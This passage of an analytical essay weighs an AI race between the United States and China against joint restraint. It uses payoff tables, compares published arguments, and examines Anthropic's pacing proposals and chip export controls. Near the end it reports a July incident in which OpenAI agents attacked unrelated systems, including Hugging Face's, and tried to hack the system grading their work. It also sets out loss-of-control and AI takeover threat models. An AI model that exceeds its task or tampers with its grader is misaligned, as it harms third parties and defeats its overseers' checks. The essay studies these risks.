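A simpler game, with illustrative numbers, isolates the effect of fearing defeat. Two countries each choose to race or hold back. Victory is worth 1, joint restraint 0.5, defeat 0 and catastrophe −4. If there is no catastrophe, a country that races alone wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives the average result for one country under three sets of assumptions. The two percentages are the risk of catastrophe when one country races and when both do.

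| What happens | Risks of 5% and 10%, defeat worth 0 | Risks of 12% and 20%, defeat worth 0 | Risks of 12% and 20%, defeat worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races alone | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 | 0.88 × 1 − 0.12 × 4 = 0.40 | 0.40 |
| It holds back alone | 0.95 × 0 − 0.05 × 4 = −0.20 | 0.88 × 0 − 0.12 × 4 = −0.48 | 0.88 × (−1) − 0.12 × 4 = −1.36 |
| Both race | 0.90 × 0.5 − 0.10 × 4 = 0.05 | 0.80 × 0.5 − 0.20 × 4 = −0.40 | 0.80 × 0 − 0.20 × 4 = −0.80 |

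At the lower risks, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. It gives 0.75 instead of 0.5 against a rival that holds back, and 0.05 instead of −0.20 against one that races. Both countries therefore race and get 0.05, although each would get 0.5 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back won't help, because each country would do better to break its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

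At 12 and 20 percent, the game becomes a trust dilemma, which other writers call a stag hunt or a coordination game. Holding back is now the best reply to restraint, by 0.50 to 0.40, but racing is still the best reply to racing, by −0.40 to −0.48. So the decision depends on p, the probability that the rival will hold back. By holding back, a country gains 0.10 if it is right about its rival and loses 0.08 if it is wrong. It should hold back if

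0.10 × p ≥ 0.08 × (1 − p), so p ≥ 0.08 / 0.18, or about 44 percent.

Now suppose that the likely winner is an autocracy and that defeat is worth −1 instead of 0. The gain from trusting a reliable rival is still 0.10, but the loss from trusting an unreliable one rises to 1.36 − 0.80 = 0.56. The required confidence is 0.56 / 0.66, or about 85 percent. It rises to 91 percent if defeat is worth −2, and to 95 percent if defeat is worth −4, the same as catastrophe.

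A government that expects an autocratic victory to mean lasting tyranny can still prefer joint restraint to a race, but it should ask for much better evidence that its rival is complying than it would if defeat looked less bad. The same is true of Chinese leaders if they expect an American victory to end their rule. The evidence also has to come in time to be useful. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that compute keeps growing during a pause, so a country that secretly resumed development would reach the old frontier sooner.

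Fear of catastrophe, by contrast, makes holding back more attractive. If catastrophe is worth −8 instead of −4 and defeat stays at −1, the required confidence falls from 85 percent to 29 percent. A country should hold back even when its rival races if the risk from a joint race is high enough. If one country racing alone creates a 12 percent risk, the risk from a joint race would have to exceed about 22 percent when defeat is worth 0, or 34 percent when it is worth −1.

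### What joint restraint is worth

Katzke and Futerman model the race as a trust dilemma in which each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. With these payoffs, cooperating is the better choice if a country is more than about 11 percent sure that its rival will cooperate. They add that the required confidence falls as the gap between the payoffs for joint restraint and a joint race widens. This is true if the gap widens because catastrophe is worse, but not if it widens because defeat is worse. In the earlier game, valuing defeat at −1 widens the gap from 0.9 to 1.3 but raises the required confidence from 44 to 85 percent.

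A prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma once the risk of catastrophe is high enough. Below that threshold, no amount of verification makes restraint attractive. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, compares the gain from victory with the loss from catastrophe, both measured from a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is a risk of 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. The game above has the same ratio, because victory is 0.5 better than joint restraint and catastrophe is 4.5 worse. A 5 percent risk from a lone racer therefore produces a prisoner's dilemma, while a 12 percent risk does not.

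The essay was a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who had claimed that mutual restraint could not work unless the risk of catastrophe was "well north of 50%". On the essay's assumptions, the risk would have to be that high only if catastrophe were no worse than victory is good, which few people who take extinction seriously would accept. Ash also stressed how terrible a rival's victory would be, but in the essay's model this doesn't move the turning point, because a state has no defeat to fear if its rival is certain to hold back.

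This is true only if restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume instead that one of two countries always gets there, either carefully or in a hurry. The first country receives A and the other receives B. If one country hurries and the other does not, the careful one still finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. Any hurrying costs both countries c. Their turning point is

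(0.5 − x) × (A − B) = c.

If the left side is larger than c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, joint care is stable as long as each country trusts the other. Suppose that A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2. The left side is then 1.8, so a c of 2 is large enough for joint care to be stable. If B falls to 0 because the likely winner is an autocrat, the left side rises to 3, and a c of 2 is too small to keep joint care stable.

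The difference matters when designing an agreement. In the illustrative game with defeat at −1, joint restraint was worth 0.5. But if restraint meant only that both countries kept building carefully until one of them won, it would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. That is less than the 0.40 a country could get by racing alone, so the prisoner's dilemma would return. A country that greatly fears defeat therefore needs an agreement that prevents either side from dominating, because making both sides more careful would still leave it with an even chance of losing.

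In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also found that cooperation depends on shared danger. The paper's series of games between the United States and China begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best policy is sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons or the chance of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous systems.

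### Races that last for years

Governments make these choices repeatedly, which can encourage restraint because each side can punish the other later. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a series of rounds that ends when AGI arrives. In one version, both countries hold back until either races, and both race from then on.

Whether this threat works depends on how soon AGI is likely to come. In an invented example, if AGI arrives in a given year, breaking the agreement that year adds 3 to a country's expected value, while racing by either country lowers the expected value for both by 1. In each year without AGI, a country gets 1 if both hold back, 0.5 if both race and 1.2 if it races alone. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, a country that breaks the agreement gains about 0.9 but loses 5.5, mostly from lost future cooperation. At 50 percent, it gains about 1.9 and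 loses only 1.5.

The threat of later punishment is therefore strongest while AGI still seems distant, and much weaker once the technology is almost ready. If each round were a prisoner's dilemma and both sides knew exactly which round would be the last, the threat would fail completely. Neither would hold back in the final round, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the start. In Root's version, repeating the game even intensifies competition. Repetition can sustain restraint only if restraint also brings better results than racing in the years before AGI.

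In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study pacing, in which developers limit their speed without stopping for good. In their model, two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. Among the equilibria they study, only racing is possible when the risk is low, and only pacing when it is high. In between, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

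Under pacing, a company that is behind races to catch up. The leader advances a chosen distance beyond the safety level, then pauses until either safety research or its rival reaches it. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but even very fast safety research does not rule out a race. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company that can hide its progress for longer can build a larger lead before anyone responds. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

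*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which stopping is irreversible and each company suspects its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate trust, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Very fast monitoring solves this problem. A slow inspection system might therefore encourage both sides to wait, while one that reported within days could lead them to stop together.

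### What the models leave out

Most of these models have only two players. With more players, a country has to trust every rival that could win. If it is 90 percent sure it can trust each of two rivals, and their decisions are independent, it is only 81 percent sure it can trust both. That would be enough for the country that needed 44 percent confidence but not for the one that needed 85 percent.

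A government that wants to hold back also has to make its own AI developers do so. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Each gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it adds. In the main example, three racing labs go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months. A common limit on research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

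Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, so they are not forecasts, but the comparison between one lab slowing and all labs slowing is still useful. If only one lab slows to the common limit, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. An American president could sincerely promise China restraint and still fail to deliver it if no rule bound the companies.

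Misperception may matter more than any of this. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. Suppose American leaders use the 12 and 20 percent figures from the illustrative game while Chinese leaders use 5 and 10. China then races whatever the United States does, and the United States races because it expects China to. Making American leaders more worried about catastrophe would change nothing unless Chinese leaders became more worried too, or American leaders became so worried that they would prefer to hold back even if China raced.

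A country can also misjudge its rival's intentions. Even if China is not racing to superintelligence, an American government that needed to be 85 percent sure of this before holding back would race if it were only 70 percent sure. If its crash programme set off a Chinese one, the result would be a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make its rival less safe and provoke the same steps in return. In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A leader who wrongly thought that a rival would soon be able to destroy the country's nuclear forces might attack first.

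Finally, a country does not have a single set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues note that an American governing party has to win a presidential election every four years. A president might take the blame for a Chinese lead within months, while a loss of control might come only under a successor. That president could rationally race even if restraint were better for the country. Voters could also push for restraint. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, but they have to consider unemployment, unrest and rivals within the party. These models all leave out such pressures, so they are better at showing what would make restraint possible than at predicting whether a particular government will choose it.

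## Weighing the case for racing against the case for restraint

Present evidence favors restraint over racing. The American lead is too short to allow much time for safety, and there is little sign that China's government is trying to reach superintelligence first. The evidence supports restraint by the United States alone much less strongly. Someone confident that China would build superintelligence regardless of what others did, and that people could control it, could reasonably choose to race.

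### Winning by a wide margin

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the fullest case for racing, relying on a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet an American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 lives and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 lives and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's technology, including guided bombs, sensors and early stealth aircraft, was 20 to 30 years ahead. If superintelligence compressed a century of military invention into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

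That requires a longer lead than the United States has. At ten times the normal pace of invention, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of progress, but a lead of four to nine months equals only about three to eight. For a six-month lead to equal 20 years, invention would have to move at 40 times its normal pace, and factories would have to keep up. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear arsenals too, with tiny drones that sabotage the weapons and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile. A country only months ahead would have little time to build these drones and interceptors, so it would have to rely on something faster, such as hacking.

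The other half of the argument is about safety, and it should interest even people who fear losing control of AI more than they fear China. Aschenbrenner expects that developers may have to pause, perhaps for six months, while AI is rapidly improving itself, or devote much of their compute to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. A country two years ahead could do either and stay ahead, but a country two months ahead would expect its rival to overtake it.

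Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would offer China a deal once it was clearly going to win the race. It would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and in return China would accept limits on dangerous AI. Aschenbrenner thinks an earlier treaty would collapse, because a country that secretly restarted its programme could gain a decisive advantage within months. The nuclear reductions of the 1980s were more stable because they left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating.

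All this depends on the leader using its lead to slow down. A six-month pause would use up most or all of the current American lead. A government that had spent years telling voters that defeat meant tyranny would also find it hard to stop just before victory. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would care about a safety regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Aschenbrenner's best reply is that a close race would be worse for safety, so anyone who wants time for caution should want a bigger lead.

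Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject another argument for speed, which is that slowing AI down might also slow the work that makes it safe, because alignment researchers need powerful models both to study and to help with the research. They answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models, so they should have learned less by the time any given level of capability arrives. This is convincing as long as time is what limits safety research. If AI did most of the safety research, six months with a better model might produce more progress than a year with a worse one, but a company in a race would be tempted to use the better model to build its successor instead.

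### What the American government means by winning

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The proposal treated AGI as something a country acquires, like a bomb, so it depends on the claim that having AGI first matters more than using it widely. A month later, Katzke and Futerman observed that most of Washington still wanted a general technological advantage over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

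The Trump administration's official aim is closer to a general advantage. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, a government web page, describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Its stated reason is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits. A country could win that contest by selling more chips and software, without building superintelligence. The administration's largest scientific programme, the Genesis Mission, is also about using AI. According to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), more than 15 agencies have committed over $5 billion to it.

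President Trump's own statements go further. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and the heads of several competitors agreed. Trump replied the next day that he wanted to keep the lead over China and that winning would help address the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead would help with safety, but his argument depends on using the lead to pause, which Trump left out. Trump accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details.

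On 29 September, AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and model reviews, and Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). American officials who mention "super intelligence" may therefore mean ordinary AI, such as a chatbot. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI efforts and keep the United States ahead.

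The task force has 120 days to do its work, and its members disagree about oversight. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles have encouraged some oversight, including voluntary reviews of leading American models that the Commerce Department has already carried out. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon worry more about slowing companies down. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through overregulation.

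Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the task force, told Curi that everyone in the administration agrees that "we need to win". His best argument against new laws is that fixed rules would quickly go out of date. That is a good reason to write flexible rules, but it doesn't show that voluntary ones are enough.

The administration has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States, like China, has not consistently tried to race. But the American president has publicly refused to slow down.

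### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would be decisive, but argue that a race for it would trap the country that started it. Suppose the United States begins a crash programme. If foreign spies can steal its results, rivals will keep up and the United States will gain no decisive lead. If spies can't steal them, rivals will see that they are about to lose and may attack before the programme is finished.

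Katzke and Futerman reject three ways out of this dilemma. The United States might hide the programme, but its data centres and electricity use would be hard to conceal. Rivals might hold off because they expected to win themselves, but then the race would be so close that nobody could be careful without risking defeat. Or rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then, they argue, the United States would have no reason to race.

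The last step is too quick. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China's government did not yet recognize the importance of AGI but eventually would, and a country might race in order to be far ahead by then. This strategy would work better for companies that advance quietly than for a government that announces a new Manhattan Project, because the announcement might alert the rival.

The strongest reply to the concern that racing could lead to war is that China would not attack a nuclear power over some data centres. Rendall and colleagues partly agree, finding it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity and expecting many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Katzke and Futerman answer that a rival might try a limited cyber or conventional attack and hope that it stayed limited. Even Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives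 to strike first, at least initially. The risk of war therefore depends mostly on whether leaders believe a decisive advantage is possible. It is small while they doubt this, but could rise quickly if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely if AI can provide a decisive advantage, as racers assume, because such an advantage probably requires extremely fast progress. Methods that controlled one generation of AI might then fail on the next, leaving very little time to find new ones. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely loss of control is.

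A proponent of racing can reply that a Chinese superintelligence would be just as hard to control. This is a good reply if China would build one anyway, but it doesn't make an American one safer. In the 2023 expert survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

The third danger is tyranny at home. Superintelligence would make a coup easier, and a secret, hurried project would give the public no say in how to prevent one. Advocates of racing can reply that a democracy can set limits in advance, but no country has yet done so.

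All three parts of this argument apply to people who want a decisive advantage. They are much weaker against someone who wants only the larger economy and market share that the administration's web page describes, because a somewhat richer America would not threaten China's survival.

### Testing the premises one at a time

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant the premises behind racing, including that somebody else is racing or soon will be, and argue that racing would still be too dangerous.

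They list five possible catastrophes, each at least as bad as 100 million deaths. AI might take over, its owners might misuse it, or a frightened rival might start a war. A series of disruptions might wear society down until it collapsed, or competing companies and governments might gradually hand power to AI systems. Alignment research directly addresses only the first. The others also need laws, institutions and agreements, which take time however clever the AI is. This weakens Aschenbrenner's plan, because a lead long enough to finish the technical work might still be too short for the political work.

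They then question whether the winner would dominate. AI may improve in many small steps, none of them decisive. A country on step 30 might dominate one on step 15 but not one on step 29. Theft also makes a large gap hard to keep. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and only level five would reliably keep out a major state that made the theft a top priority. Aschenbrenner agrees that security is poor and wants the laboratories locked down. If companies can secure their models in time, the argument from theft becomes much weaker.

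The paper summarises its case by changing the payoffs in a game between two countries. It warns that only the order of the payoffs matters. Each row of the table includes the changes made in the rows above it.

| View of the race | Both hold back | One races alone | One holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is riskier than its proponents think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
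| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation and deterrence can reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, even with the risks raised and the prize lowered, a country does as well by racing as by holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races. So it should still race unless it is certain that its rival will hold back. Holding back becomes attractive only in the last row, where a country needs to be about 33 percent confident that its rival will do the same. The case for restraint therefore depends most on the premise that cooperation can work. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's doubts about treaties could accept every earlier objection to racing and still want to race.

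The authors could have made their case without relying so heavily on cooperation. They lower the payoff for both countries racing to account for the added danger, but they don't lower it for a country that races alone, although that country could also lose control. If racing alone were worth 2 instead of 3 in the third row, a country would do better to hold back whenever it was more than 50 percent confident that its rival would too. Aschenbrenner would answer that a country racing alone has time to be careful. The disagreement is then about whether it would use that time to be careful.

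### Provoking the rival

Rendall and colleagues (2026) focus on the risks of being overtaken, starting a war and losing control. The risk of being overtaken seems an odd argument against racing, because a country that holds back can also be overtaken. Amadori and colleagues note that even people who want democracies to win do not confidently predict that they will, and treat racing as a way to improve the odds.

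The risk of being overtaken counts against racing only if an American race makes China compete much harder. Suppose China has a 10 percent chance of reaching superintelligence first if the United States does not race. An American race cuts this to 5 percent if China doesn't react, but raises it to 25 percent if China starts a crash programme. If the chance of provoking such a programme is above 25 percent, racing makes China more likely to get there first. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely believed. The best reply is that China's leaders will decide whether to race based on their own reasons, and already know what American companies are doing.

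Rendall and colleagues worry that mistakes, as well as deliberate attacks, could lead to war. Analysts can count missiles and aircraft, but they cannot easily measure how much AI adds to an army's strength, so both sides might expect to win the same war. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its weapons. Automation would also leave leaders less time to think. Better AI could prevent some of these mistakes by improving intelligence, but leaders would first have to know when to trust it.

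The third risk, losing control, supports one kind of restraint that doesn't require rivals to trust each other, which is sharing what they learn about alignment. Each has a reason to share because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment methods is harder because a method that makes a model more obedient may also make it more useful to an army.

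### If only one country holds back

The most common objection to restraint is that it hands the lead to a less careful country. Leavy argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and that slowing down would hurt the United States' chances of doing either. Supplying those models would bring China influence, but that is far from a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner gives a more serious version of the objection, in which China steals an American model, takes fewer precautions and reaches superintelligence first.

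Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the objection succeeds. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and then either lose control of it or gain a decisive advantage. The United States considers all these outcomes equally bad, so it builds because that carries the lower risk.

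In this example the United States has almost finished the race. A country deciding whether to start one also has to count the dangers it would face along the way. If it adds a 5 percent chance of war and a 10 percent chance that China wins anyway to the 10 percent risk in the example, and treats the three risks as independent, its chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 77 percent. That leaves a 23 percent risk of disaster, slightly more than the 20 percent it would face by holding back. The objection is therefore stronger near the end of a race than at the beginning.

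Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any rival is certain to race, and they add that one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. The objection still holds if the rival would race regardless.

The case for racing also assumes that China would be less careful, but autocracies are not necessarily less careful. Few leading Chinese labs have published safety evaluations, but Chinese developers must pass a government security assessment before releasing a public chatbot, while the US Commerce Department's reviews are voluntary. Neither fact shows which country would be more careful with a superintelligence.

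Finally, the United States could hold back without giving away its lead by protecting its models from theft and restricting chip exports, neither of which requires any developer to take more risks. Supporters of racing and of restraint can both back better security, since a stolen model would leave the leader less time to be careful.

### Judgements that would change the answer

The table lists the judgements that should move someone towards one side or the other.

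| Judgement | Favours racing | Favours restraint |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's plans | Its government would build superintelligence whatever others did | It mainly wants applications, or would race only in reply |
| Control of superintelligence | Methods of control keep working as models become much more capable | New models often behave in ways that tests did not predict |
| Length of the lead | Around two years, with a firm plan to spend part of it on safety | A few months |
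| Harm if an autocracy wins | It would probably rule the world, and no one could check an agreement | It would gain influence, but other states could still resist |
| Effect on the leading democracy | Courts and elections would still limit the winner | The race would give a few people unchecked power |

The first two rows matter most. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States should hold back if the chance of losing control is 25 percent instead of 10, or if the chance that China builds superintelligence is 5 percent instead of 20. Two people who agree about everything else in the table will therefore disagree about racing if one thinks control is nearly solved and China unstoppable, and the other thinks the opposite.

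The table omits whether a lead would be decisive because that doesn't by itself favour racing or restraint. A decisive lead makes winning more valuable, but it also gives the rival more reason to attack and makes a loss of control more destructive.

Fear of an autocratic victory can be a reason to race or a reason for restraint, depending on whether anyone can check what the rival is doing. Two people who equally fear a Chinese victory could disagree about racing because only one of them thinks inspectors could catch a secret programme in time.

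## Keeping a lead and using it to slow down

A country can try to stay ahead of autocratic rivals and then use some of its lead to make AI safe. The time it can gain is roughly the length of its lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hopes for an extra year or two. Most estimates put the American lead at four to nine months, so the United States could gain a year or two only if it lengthened its lead or China slowed down too.

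### From the entente to pacing

The original version of the strategy called for getting ahead but not for slowing down. Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly, protect its supply chain, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would have less to gain from competing and more to gain from accepting the same offer.

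In a May 2026 essay, Anthropic described two possible versions of 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from copying its models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American company makes a large advance, no Chinese company matches it until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set the rules. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. Anthropic thus already saw a long lead as a way to protect safety work, but it did not propose that American developers slow down.

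That changed over the summer. In June, Anthropic asked developers to prepare a way to slow or stop together if AI began improving itself too fast to manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives the full text and an early breakdown of the signers: 546 at Anthropic (9.8 percent of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 at Google and its AI lab DeepMind (1.9 percent). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

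The statement calls only for the means to slow down later, though people sometimes cite it as a call to slow down now. This narrower request made it easier to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger.

By September, Amodei wanted developers to slow down immediately. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. There had also been an accident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within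 six to 12 months.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023. In his view, models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act independently, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. The September plan has three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside the company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

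In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned this into an outline for American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and a power to block models whose safety measures haven't kept up with their capabilities. Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

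### How much time a lead can buy

A leader that is eight months ahead can halve its pace for 16 months before a follower moving at its usual pace draws level. In that time, the leader makes eight months' progress and the follower makes 16. The leader would have needed only eight months to get as far at full speed, so slowing down gives it eight extra months for safety work.

Slowing down partially gains no more time than stopping completely. If the lead is L months and the leader moves at a fraction k of its normal pace, the follower catches up after L / (1 − k) months. By then the leader has made k × L / (1 − k) months' worth of normal progress. The time gained is the difference between these two numbers, which equals L for any k below 1.

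The leader's pace does determine which models it can study in the extra time. A leader that stops completely spends all eight months on the models it already has. One that moves at three quarters of its normal pace spreads them over the next 24 months' worth of progress. A leader can also slow down later, when models are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research, though it risks losing the lead before using it. If it wants to finish three months ahead instead of level, it gains only five months.

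The result changes if the follower depends on the leader. Suppose half of the follower's progress comes from copying what the leader did eight months earlier. For the first eight months the follower doesn't slow down, because it's copying work the leader did before slowing down. After that, half of its progress slows in step with the leader's.

| Leader's pace | Follower works alone: draws level after | Time gained | Follower copies half: draws level after | Time gained |
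|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Half | 16 months | 8 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Three quarters | 32 months | 8 months | 56 months | 14 months |

If the follower advances only by copying the leader, the leader gains more time by slowing down than by stopping, because the follower can't catch up while the leader keeps moving. If the leader halved its pace, the follower would stay eight months behind, but the leader's advantage would shrink from eight months of progress at the original pace to four.

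*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that this dependence justifies American limits even without a deal with China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Nobody knows what share of Chinese progress comes from copying, so it's unclear which columns of the table are closer to the truth. That share matters for Amodei's claim that developers could slow down together without sacrificing the American lead. If Chinese labs mostly do their own work, each month that American developers gain by slowing down shortens their lead by a month.

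### Chip export controls

Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The United States has restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China since 2019 and of AI chips since 2022, and it tightened the rules in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to CNAS (2025). In January 2025 the Biden administration also capped sales to most other countries, but the government has since withdrawn those caps. The Trump administration loosened the controls further by allowing H200 sales, but China still can't buy the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits.

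The controls have large gaps. They don't cover remote use, so Alibaba and ByteDance can train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. Smuggling also seems to be more extensive than the $160 million case of 2025 suggested. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

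Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills to strengthen export controls. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review chip sales to China, and the Chip Security Act would make exporters check where their chips end up. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

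Slowing the follower makes a lead last longer. If chip shortages cut the follower to three quarters of its normal pace, a leader with eight months' more progress, moving at half pace, would stay ahead for 32 months instead of 16. Its slowdown would then add 16 months for safety instead of eight.

Opponents argue that China learned to do without American chips because of the controls. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026) says the Biden administration's restrictions pushed Chinese firms to build their own supply chain, and that American companies lost their hold on the market as a result. Anthropic replies that China's big state programmes for semiconductors began years before the controls, and that Huawei is falling further behind. According to one analysis it cites, Huawei will produce 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, down from 4 percent in 2026.

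Chinese executives also describe the shortage as a serious problem. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that the problem was the bans on advanced chips and that "money has never been the problem." But other Chinese companies seem to be short of money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* lists limited capital alongside the controls as a reason for the shortage, and notes that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion over three years while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in one year. So the controls explain only part of China's disadvantage.

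All this suggests that the controls work for the next few years. Over 10 or 15 years, Chinese chipmakers could benefit a great deal from a home market without American competitors. So the controls make the most sense to someone who expects superintelligence soon.

The risk of provoking China is harder to dismiss. Bauschard asks how Beijing would respond if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The entente's openly stated aim was for adversaries to give up competing. According to RealClearPolicy, Amodei has compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but objects to presenting them in such adversarial terms. The United States could drop the talk of victory without losing anything, but Chinese leaders would still notice that they were being denied chips.

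### Copying and theft

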